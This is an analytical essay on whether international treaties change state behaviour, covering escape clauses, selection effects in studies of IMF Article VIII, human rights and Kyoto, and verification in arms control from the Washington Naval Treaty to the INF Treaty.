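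James Murdoch and Todd Sandler gave reason to doubt how much of the Montreal Protocol's design was needed. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), they studied the CFC emissions of 61 countries in the late 1980s. Many countries cut their emissions before the protocol's limits applied, and by more than it required. The pattern of cuts resembled what Murdoch and Sandler would expect if each country had done what suited it, given its income and other circumstances. This suggests that the early treaty mostly recorded what its members were ready to do anyway.

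Barrett reported a 1988 US government estimate that the country would gain more than sixty times what it spent even if it made the required cuts alone. A country with payoffs like those isn't in a prisoner's dilemma and has no reason to cheat.

But the treaty may also have caused some of the early cuts, because chemical companies knew from 1987 that limits were coming and had reason to start on substitutes before the limits took effect. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence is also of little use for judging the 1990s, when the members moved from partial cuts to a complete phase-out and brought in large developing countries with much less to gain. The trade restrictions and the fund probably mattered most for those late joiners. The protocol may therefore have changed little in its first stage and a good deal in its second.

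### When patience makes agreement harder

A state that cares about the future is easier to hold to a treaty, as the missile game showed. But James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the same patience makes the treaty harder to negotiate. When the future matters more, "both states choose tougher and tougher bargaining strategies on average" (quoted in Rosendorff and Milner, *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, 2001).

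Suppose two states can sign either of two agreements, and each state would get 3 a year from the one it prefers and 2 a year from the other. A state that holds out for a year forgoes the 2 it could have had by giving in. If its rival gives in first, it gains an extra 1 in every later year. At a discount rate of 20 percent, that gain is worth 5 today, so holding out makes sense only if the rival is at least 40 percent likely to give in during the year. At 5 percent, the gain is worth 20, and a 10 percent chance is enough. States patient enough to have the lower discount rate would keep either agreement, but they may take years to sign one.

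Fearon's argument implies that governments whose talks fail may still be capable of keeping an agreement. Their hard bargaining may even be a sign that they expect any agreement to last. Stronger enforcement provisions can also make agreement harder to reach, because they give each government more reason to hold out for better terms.

When states are unsure who will benefit from an agreement, they can make it shorter. If they will renegotiate in five years, a bad deal matters less, and the prospect of a next agreement can still discourage cheating. Koremenos finds that over 80 percent of the economic agreements in the sample have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones, which is consistent with such uncertainty.

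### Promises that are weak on purpose

Another response is the escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. Almost every trade agreement has one. Rosendorff and Milner argue that states include them because of domestic uncertainty, which may also have kept GATT's penalties weak. Without an escape clause, a government in a slump must either comply or wreck the agreement, so one bad year can end cooperation that both sides still want.

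An escape clause has to carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time. Suppose a government gains 20 by raising a tariff in an ordinary year and 150 in a slump, and would lose 120 if the agreement collapsed. If the penalty is 10, the government uses the clause every year. A penalty of 130 is too high for it ever to use the clause, so it breaks the agreement in a slump. With any penalty between 20 and 120, it complies in ordinary years, uses the clause in a slump and returns to compliance afterwards. Under world trade rules, the usual penalty is compensation for the affected exporters or equivalent tariffs in return.

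Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make bargaining easier, because a state that can adjust its obligations later has less to lose from the initial terms. They say some trade agreements would have been politically impossible without such a clause. A clause that looks like a loophole can therefore increase a treaty's effect. It also makes the compliance rate harder to interpret, because a government that raises a tariff under the clause is complying with the treaty, even though the treaty exists to prevent such increases.

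Escape clauses don't suit every problem. They work in trade because one country's tariff does limited and reversible damage. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no escape clauses. If a clause had let a state exceed the missile limits during two difficult years, the state would still have had the extra missiles afterwards.

States often weaken their own promises by making them non-binding or by leaving out monitoring and courts. Guzman finds this puzzling because credibility is already scarce. In *The Cost of Credibility*, he argues that stronger commitments cause losses when they fail. In a private lawsuit, the loser pays the winner, so one party's loss is the other's gain. But when a state damages its reputation by breaking a treaty, its victim doesn't receive what the state loses, so the parties are worse off overall.

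Suppose compliance is worth 10 to the two parties together, and without a court they comply 80 percent of the time, for an average of 8. If a court raises the compliance rate to 90 percent, they average 9 minus a tenth of the joint value lost in each violation under the court, so the court is worthwhile if that loss is less than 10. If the court raises compliance only to 82 percent, it is worthwhile only if the loss is less than about 1.1. We would therefore expect states to leave courts out where they expect to comply anyway, and also where a court wouldn't stop them from cheating. An outsider who sees a treaty without a court can't tell which of these reasons the negotiators had.

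### Criticisms of the theory

Alexander Wendt, a constructivist whom the editors invited to comment on the 2001 collection, doubted that calculation explains as much as they thought. He argued that states may choose a rule because it seems appropriate, and noted that no human rights treaty has an exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues replied that escape clauses were more common in human rights agreements (24 percent) than in economic ones (5.4 percent). The figures show that human rights treaties aren't always rigid, but not why governments wanted the exceptions. Wendt also objected that the theory's account of uncertainty assumes the possible outcomes and their odds are known. The editors conceded that the theory has little to offer when states can't list what might happen.

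Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, accepts the rationalist approach but thinks the Rational Design project applied it badly. He finds little in it about power, although a strong state can often get the design it prefers or pay others to accept it, and little about existing institutions, which states may reuse because building a new one takes a lot of work. Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam make a similar criticism in *Design in Context* (2014). States with existing agreements between them know more about each other's behavior, so two pairs of states with the same problem may reasonably write different treaties.

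Duffield's harshest criticisms concern the evidence. Nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two or fewer of the eight studies, the studies measured the same concept in different ways, and several noted that a problem existed without asking how severe it was. One finding in favour of restricted membership came from the treaties on prisoners of war, which any state can join. These criticisms justify setting aside the 70 percent success rate. Koremenos's later work addresses several of them by using a random sample and consistent definitions, but it still depends on coders' judgments about what each government had reason to fear.

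For tempted states, a more important limitation is the theory's assumptions. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states generally value the future enough to make cooperation possible, and they set aside crises in which immediate incentives outweigh everything else. They mention arms control where a first strike could paralyse the victim, but only as an example of an extreme enforcement problem. The theory is therefore better at explaining how states improve agreements they had a fair chance of keeping than whether any design could prevent a breakout.

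### Good fit and actual effect

Koremenos argues that governments wouldn't haggle over the details of treaties if law didn't matter to them. The United States and the Soviet Union fought hard with non-nuclear states over how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty should last, and American experts were alarmed in 2009 when an arms treaty expired and its inspections of Russian nuclear forces ended. This is good evidence that governments expect the provisions to make a difference, but it doesn't show that the provisions work. Downs acknowledges that governments could be wrong to think enforcement works. Governments also haggle over who will pay and how a treaty will look at home.

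A treaty can fit its problem perfectly without changing how states behave. If states have no reason to cheat, the theory predicts a treaty without punishments, whether or not they needed a treaty. Strict inspections, meanwhile, may attract mainly states that already intended to comply. This selection effect can make a strict design look effective even when its members would have complied without it.

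Koremenos's data can show which provisions tend to accompany which problems, but not what the same states would have done under a different treaty. The tanker study can show how behavior differed between two kinds of rule, because the same owners faced both. Researchers seldom get such a comparison, since governments usually write one rule for a problem, and by the time they replace it, prices, technology and politics have often changed too.

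## Telling a treaty's effect from the choice to join it

Researchers can be misled about whether a treaty works when they start, as they often do, by comparing the states that joined with those that stayed out. One example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) charter, the promise to leave current payments unrestricted. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, used data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for states that had not.

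The difference is 50 percentage points, but the figures could have been nearly the same if the treaty had no effect. Suppose 50 governments favour free payments and restrict them in 20 percent of years, while 50 others favour controls and restrict payments in 80 percent of years, whether or not they have joined the treaty. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second accept the article, members will restrict payments in 26 percent of years and non-members in 74 percent. The whole gap is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from which governments joined.

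Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Mostly sick people would take it, so a useful drug could look harmful. Doctors avoid this by assigning patients to the drug or a placebo at random. Nobody can assign treaties to governments at random, so researchers need other ways to estimate what members would have done without joining.

### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

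Researchers can compare members of a treaty with non-members that are alike in other respects. Regression adjusts for measured differences, such as income or growth. Matching pairs each member with a similar non-member and discards states without a good match. Both methods assume that the researcher has measured every important factor that affects both joining and conduct. If two countries have the same income, debts and trade, but only one has a finance minister determined to free the economy, the minister's influence will look like an effect of the treaty.

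A selection model is meant to correct for causes that nobody has measured. The researcher first predicts whether each state will join, based on its circumstances. A state that joins despite a low predicted chance probably had some unmeasured reason to do so. If such states also comply more than their circumstances would suggest, the researcher attributes both the joining and the extra compliance to a common hidden cause and subtracts its influence from the treaty's apparent effect. The calculation usually assumes that the hidden causes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can observe. To rely less on that assumption, the researcher needs a variable that affects whether states join but does not otherwise affect their conduct.

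Economists call such a variable an instrument, and they can also use it without a full selection model. Suppose some constitutions require one parliamentary vote to ratify a treaty and others require two. Of the one-vote countries, 60 percent join, and the whole group, including those that don't join, restricts payments in 46 percent of years on average. Of the two-vote countries, 40 percent join, and the group's average is 50 percent. Membership differs by 20 percentage points and restrictions differ by 4, so joining lowers the chance of restrictions by 4/0.2, or 20 points. This estimate is correct only if the voting rule has no other connection with payments. It also applies only to states whose decision to join depended on the extra vote, and the treaty may affect them differently from states that were always going to join.

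If nearly every state has joined a treaty, there may be no non-members left for comparison. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* studies that treaty's effect on worldwide cigarette consumption using an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened after the treaty. This method assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else important changed at the same time. The study also separates the treaty's effect from that of the policies the treaty recommends. A policy may reduce smoking wherever a government adopts it, but the treaty has no effect through that policy if those governments would have adopted it anyway.

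If some states stay out of a treaty, researchers can subtract the change among non-members from the change among members. When restrictions fall by 30 points among members and 20 among non-members over the same years, the estimated effect is 10 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the treaty. It can miss much of the effect if members started to reform early because they planned to join.

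### The dispute over Article VIII

Article VIII is a good case for these methods because states accept it voluntarily and at different times. A country can belong to the IMF for decades under a transitional arrangement that lets it keep its restrictions. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that only about half of members accept the article within 31 years of joining. Acceptance is permanent, but the IMF does not directly reward it and rarely punishes a breach.

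Some governments have broken the promise. The article bound both the Dominican Republic and El Salvador throughout the 31 years of the study. The Dominican Republic restricted payments in every one of those years, and El Salvador restricted them until 1993. Restrictions can help a government conserve foreign currency in a crisis, so many states bound by the article have had a reason to defect.

Simmons argues that accepting the article stakes a government's reputation with traders and investors, who can take their business to other countries. To test for an effect, Simmons compared 133 countries over an average of 20 years, adjusting for growth, currency reserves, the balance of payments, use of IMF loans, other economic conditions and how long each country had gone without restrictions. For otherwise identical countries, the estimated chance of restrictions was 87 percent without the commitment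 and 69 percent with it.

The estimated effect was largest, at about 27 points, two years after a country's last restriction. After five years it was about 2 points, because few countries returned to restrictions after that long, whether or not they had accepted the article. Simmons concludes that the promise helps most in the early years, when the officials who ran the old controls may still be in place and businesses have not yet adjusted. But Simmons did not model the choice to accept the article, citing among other reasons the difficulty of finding a suitable instrumental variable.

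Von Stein examined states' conduct before they accepted the IMF article. The share restricting payments fell from 70 percent to 31 percent, starting about four years before acceptance. During those four years, states that would later accept the article behaved no differently from states already bound by it. The IMF generally encouraged a government to accept only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions, so good conduct often led to acceptance.

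These governments may have reformed early because they planned to accept, in which case the treaty deserves some credit. Von Stein doubts this, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of acceptance. A government trying to build a good reputation would have little reason to reform for four years and then relapse. States that would eventually accept also restricted payments less than states that never accepted, even more than four years before acceptance. That suggests a lasting difference between the two groups, although it does not rule out early reform by some states.

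Von Stein then used a selection model to account for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Among states that accepted, unmeasured reasons for accepting and unmeasured reasons for restricting payments had a correlation of −0.53, meaning that governments unusually likely to accept were also unusually unlikely to restrict payments. After this correction, Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country freed its payments, and had almost no effect from the second year on. Von Stein attributed 31 to 95 percent of the standard estimate to selection, depending on how long a country had been free of restrictions, and concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that would not comply.

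Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. The concern for reputation that deters likely violators from signing may also restrain members when conditions later change in ways they did not foresee. Evidence of screening therefore does not show that the treaty has no effect on the states that join.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's selection model. The model included a variable marking the years after a state accepted the article. Only states that have accepted can have such years, so the variable predicts membership perfectly, and the statistical technique cannot give a valid estimate. When Simmons and Hopkins reran the model without the correction for hidden causes, the estimated effect was 13.7 points in the first year after a restriction and 16.4 in the second. With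 the correction, it was 9.8 and 12.9. Selection on hidden causes therefore explained only about 4 points in each year. Much of the remaining gap between the two studies came from how they adjusted for the passage of time.

That result weakens both von Stein's conclusion and the original finding. Simmons and Hopkins accept that either way of adjusting for time is reasonable, and von Stein's would have cut the estimated effect in Simmons's study roughly in half. Even the smaller effect is proportionally large, lowering a country's chance of returning to restrictions from 24 percent to 11 percent.

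Simmons and Hopkins then used matching. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country accepted the article in the fifth year. They compared these with 1,634 periods in which a country did not accept. Most of these 1,634 were poor comparisons, because their average estimated chance of accepting was 2 percent, against 43 percent for the countries that did accept. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 had a close enough match, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. The two countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often in the first four years. They were also similar in their openness to foreign capital and their membership of the world trade system, which Simmons and Hopkins used as signs of a government's will to liberalise.

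In the year of acceptance, members were 17.7 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 35.6. The next year, the difference was 24.2 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Members and non-members, unadjusted | 50 points |
| Simmons, adjusting for measured conditions | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
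| Von Stein, selection model | 13 points in the first year after restrictions end, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching | 17.7 points in the year of acceptance, 24.2 in the next |

The last interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points, so the two corrected estimates are closer than the argument makes them seem. The estimates also describe different states. The matched members were still restricting payments about 66 percent of the time in the year before they accepted, whereas most members had already reformed. States that put off reform until the last moment are more like the states this debate is about, which have a reason to defect.

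Matching countries on their past records cannot rule out a later change in what a government wants. Suppose two countries have identical records for four years, and then one elects a government that wants open markets. The new government removes the restrictions and accepts the article within a few months. The two countries' conduct would diverge at acceptance, even if the new government would have removed the restrictions without the article. Some effect in the first year or two seems likely, since it appears under several methods, but its size is uncertain, and none of the studies finds much effect after five years.

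### When no partner will retaliate

The selection problem may work in the opposite direction for human rights treaties. Geisinger and Stein (2008), in *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, point out that a state is very unlikely to mistreat its own citizens because another state has broken such a treaty. Other governments are also unlikely to impose sanctions for the breach, so reciprocity and retaliation do very little to enforce the treaty. Geisinger and Stein suggest that a government that wants to keep using child labour would join a treaty against it to gain other states' esteem. If repressive governments join for praise and expect no penalty, members may have worse records than similar non-members even if the treaty does no harm.

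Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly four decades. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after Hathaway adjusted for other influences, ratification often went with worse practices than expected. One explanation was that governments get credit for ratifying, which relieves pressure for real change. The study adjusted only for measured differences, so it could not rule out that governments ratified because they were already under criticism for getting worse.

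Researchers usually measure torture and political imprisonment from reports by monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that these monitors have become stricter and better informed. A country that tortures fewer people than it did in 1980 may therefore get the same score. Since more countries have ratified treaties over the same period, the rising standard can make ratification look useless or harmful. When Fariss allowed for it, the association between ratifying the Convention against Torture and respect for human rights changed from negative to positive. That removes one reason to think the treaty did harm, but the positive association may still reflect which states chose to ratify.

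Simmons's 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* examines how treaties are enforced from within a country. A ratified treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers a rule to cite in court and help campaigners recruit supporters. People need this help less in a stable democracy and have little chance to use it in a harsh dictatorship. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries between these extremes, especially those moving towards democracy. An average over all members would understate the effect in these countries because it includes many others where the treaty changes little.

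Yonatan Lupu found in *Best Evidence* (2013) that joining the main treaty on civil and political rights improved respect for freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion, but had no significant effect on torture, killings or disappearances. Lupu's explanation for the difference is that a newspaper ban leaves public evidence, whereas a government can hide what happens in a prison cell. This fits Simmons's account and suggests that domestic courts, which can enforce only what a claimant can prove, are weakest against the abuses a government most wants to conceal.

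In another study from the same year, *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, Lupu dealt with selection by estimating each state's general attitude to such commitments from the other treaties it had joined, then comparing states with similar attitudes. The women's rights convention still had a positive effect, but the torture convention and the civil and political rights treaty had no significant effect on the abuses studied. This method captures more of a government's hidden preferences than income or trade can, but governments that have signed the same treaties may still differ in how seriously they take them.

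### Emissions under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits for most rich countries and the former Soviet bloc, but none for developing countries. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012). They used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument for Kyoto commitments, reasoning that governments willing to join one multilateral agreement are more willing to join another, and that the court does not directly affect emissions. They found that a Kyoto commitment reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent.

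"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" estimates that commitments under the Kyoto Protocol cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent. It found no reduction in the country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from everything its people consume, including imports. If a country closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from abroad, its domestic emissions fall but its footprint may not. A government that promised to cut domestic emissions has complied whether or not the footprint falls, so the treaty can change the conduct it regulates without helping the climate. To separate the treaty's effect from the choice to join it, the paper uses membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries took on Kyoto commitments. But governments that support an international court may be greener for other reasons, which would then explain part of the 7 percent.

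In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017), Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found very little evidence that the Kyoto Protocol had reduced even domestic emissions in the major emitters they examined. They used a method called synthetic control, which combines several countries without emissions limits into an artificial one whose earlier emissions follow those of the country under study. The estimated effect is how much less the real country later emits than the artificial one. Yet when Nada Maamoun used a related method on a larger group of countries in *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019), the estimate was again a reduction of about 7 percent.

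The studies disagree partly because they examine different countries, and an effect in a small economy may be absent in a large one. They also need a comparison group, and most countries without limits were poorer and growing faster than those with them. The results also depend on the starting date, because governments agreed the protocol in 1997 but it took effect only in 2005. Starting in 2005 puts any cuts made in preparation into the baseline and may underestimate the effect, while starting in 1997 includes years when many governments were still unsure whether the treaty would ever bind them.

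### Pooling the evidence

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined results from many such studies. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to pool, yielding 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

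According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may have joined for diplomatic rewards. But every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so there is almost no comparison group, and the estimates must rely heavily on differences in when states joined. GATT, which does not regulate child labour, was associated with one of the largest reductions in it.

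Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only feature of treaty design that seemed to improve results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school, but selection affects this comparison too, because negotiators decide which treaties will have enforcement. A simple comparison will understate the benefit of enforcement if negotiators include it mainly where states are strongly tempted to cheat, and overstate it if governments accept it mainly where they already expect to comply.

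The same problem arises with the finding that treaties negotiated in smaller forums did better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large forums weaken a text until everyone can accept it. In an interview with Nautilus, one of the researchers offered another explanation, that members of a small forum may already think alike. In that case, negotiating in a smaller forum would not help states that disagree.

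The pooled effects were also larger when studies measured them from signing than from ratification, and Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders that there was no effect when measured from the date a treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiation and social pressure may matter more than legal duty. But early compliance would produce the same pattern, because a state that reforms between signing and ratification will show little further change when the treaty becomes binding, even if it reformed because of the coming legal duty.

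Hoffman and colleagues converted estimates to z-statistics so that they could combine outcomes as different as trade and torture. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, so it depends on both the size of the effect and the precision of the study. An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 has a z-statistic of 4, while an effect of 20 points with a standard error of 10 has a z-statistic of 2. Trade economists can often use records for thousands of pairs of countries, which makes their estimates precise. The results are therefore stronger evidence that trade treaties have some effect than that they have a larger effect than other treaties.

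Researchers have disagreed even about trade. Andrew Rose's *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004) found little evidence that members of the world trade system traded more than non-members. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei replied in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (2007) that membership greatly increased the trade of rich countries, which had made large tariff cuts, but not the trade of many developing countries, which had made few. We would expect this pattern if the effect depends on how much a state had to change.

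### The states that wanted to defect

These averages combine the states that the marginal-compliance test is meant to count with all the others. Suppose a treaty has 100 members and has no effect on 90 of them, but reduces the chance of a violation by 60 percentage points in the other 10. The average effect is 6 points. If the study's margin of error is 8 points, that result will not be statistically significant, even though the treaty had a large effect on every state that was open to influence. An average of zero may also combine states that improved with states that used membership as cover for doing worse.

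Few of these studies isolate the states with a reason to defect. Simmons's work comes closest. It finds the largest effects in countries that have just lifted restrictions on payments and in countries moving towards democracy, where the temptation to reverse course is probably strong. But researchers who test enough groups will find apparent effects by chance. If a treaty has no effect, testing 20 separate groups at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce one false positive on average. Choosing the groups beforehand gives some protection. Hoffman and colleagues did this in their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which listed comparisons by field and by enforcement mechanism. A group such as "governments that wanted to cheat" is harder to define in advance, because governments hide that wish.

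The states most tempted to defect may refuse to join, in which case researchers can only guess how the treaty would have affected them from members that resemble them. If they join and cheat in secret, the data may record them as compliant. The 2022 synthesis also covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out agreements between two rivals, such as the original Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Even in a large treaty, one state's conduct can matter more than the average effect. If a treaty stops one government in a hundred from building a bomb and changes nothing in the other 99, its average effect is 1 percentage point, which few of these studies could distinguish from zero.

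## Arms control, where cheating can pay most

Arms control often involves only two governments, so the best evidence comes from individual cases, some of which have archives that record what each side feared.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. A deal to stop arming could give two rivals the same outcome without that expense, yet governments have made few such deals. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a government can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect its forces.

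Their explanation is that verifying compliance can endanger the state being inspected. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, so inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can be too dangerous for the other.

### The security cost of inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. A deal has to meet two requirements.

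The first is transparency. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of success. If it fails, the watching state has a probability *τ* of detecting it. A finished weapon becomes known at once. Let *S* be the largest reward the watching state could offer for compliance, and *G* the value of the new weapon compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount on the next period, the state complies if

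(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

The second requirement is security. Inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or win an arms race than keep the deal. The inspected state can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. A deal is possible only if peace is valuable enough to leave both states at least as well off as these alternatives would.

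For example, suppose the reward is worth 20 and an effort to arm costs 1. Spying alone would detect 20 percent of efforts, and inspections that detected more than 50 percent would expose too many secrets.

| Chance of success per period | Value of the weapon | Detection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 17% | A deal without inspectors |
| 20% | 60 | 44% | A deal with inspectors |
| 10% | 160 | 72% | No deal |

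Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. With perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of a breach immediately and respond as fast as it would have without a treaty. But this holds only if complying with the treaty doesn't slow its response. A state that has closed its missile factories will take longer to respond than one that never stopped building.

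Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents plot against him. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss the danger the next inspection would pose to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

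Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war. Their claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. The tapes are still good evidence that a government can have a reason other than cheating to refuse inspection.

### Battleships

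In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and agreed to build almost none for ten years. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the talks by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 of these ships, finished or unfinished, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons, but the final terms spared a few of them.

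Navies would soon have scrapped many of the older ships anyway, so the new ones are a better test of the treaty's effect. The United States abandoned six large battleships on the slipways and sank another, the *Washington*, as a target when it was about three quarters complete. Congress was already reluctant to pay for the fleet, and the Japanese navy took about a third of Japan's budget, so some of these cuts would probably have come without a treaty. But neither country wanted to stop building while the other continued.

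The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build, and the navies that had stopped building battleships began to compete in cruisers. If they had stopped because of thrift or pacifism, they should have built fewer cruisers too. The treaty therefore probably did restrain battleship building, but some of the savings went into other weapons.

The treaty did not have or need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman recount that the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the response window was long. This window is the time in which a victim can detect a breach and answer it before the advantage becomes decisive.

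The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection if it learned of the shortage.

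Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began to build the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. It hid the ship behind screens so effectively that American intelligence underestimated its size and guns. But the Americans knew that Japan was building battleships, and they built their own during the four years Japan took to complete the *Yamato*.

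### Germ weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers had concluded that the weapons added little to a country with nuclear bombs and that poorer states might copy them. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The treaty therefore did little to make the United States disarm.

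The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its programme. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

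The United States would have complied without the treaty and the Soviet Union violated it, so by the marginal-compliance test the treaty had almost no effect on either superpower in its first two decades. It may have restrained other countries, or kept later American governments from restarting the programme, but we can't tell from the superpowers' record.

The convention gave its members no right to inspect one another. A state could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Without inspections, America's restraint was also hard to believe, though it was real. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The Soviet programme may have been partly a response to an American one that no longer existed.

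Later attempts at inspection faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, arguing that it would expose secrets of American companies and defensive research without catching determined cheats. The State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

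### Missiles destroyed under inspection

During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limits that each could check from a distance. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos. Satellites were much less useful for counting smaller missiles on trucks, which could move at night.

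The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with these mobile missiles by banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes.

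The second round produced a narrower plan, which included permanent monitoring at one production plant. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Some cheating would have remained possible elsewhere. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals had resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

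Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Many were modern weapons that neither side would probably have given up alone, so the treaty's effect looks large. Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy deserves some of the credit, since he also cut Soviet forces unilaterally. But the United States had deployed its missiles in response to the Soviet ones and had little reason to remove them without a matching cut.

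Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, and Russia later developed a new cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2018, the US director of national intelligence said Russia had tested it in the late 2000s, first at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then at short range from a mobile one. Together, he said, these tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the breach and made accusations of its own.

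Sceptics often complain about this kind of delay. The National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative American research group, argues that Washington is slow to act on breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process (NIPP 2026). If that is right, detection deters less than the model assumes, since in the model the victim responds as soon as it knows of a breach. The slow response was not disastrous in this case, because both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons and the new missile gave Russia no decisive lead.

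The United States tested a missile with a formerly banned range sixteen days after leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine later that year, and in August 2025 Russia dropped its declared moratorium on deploying such weapons.

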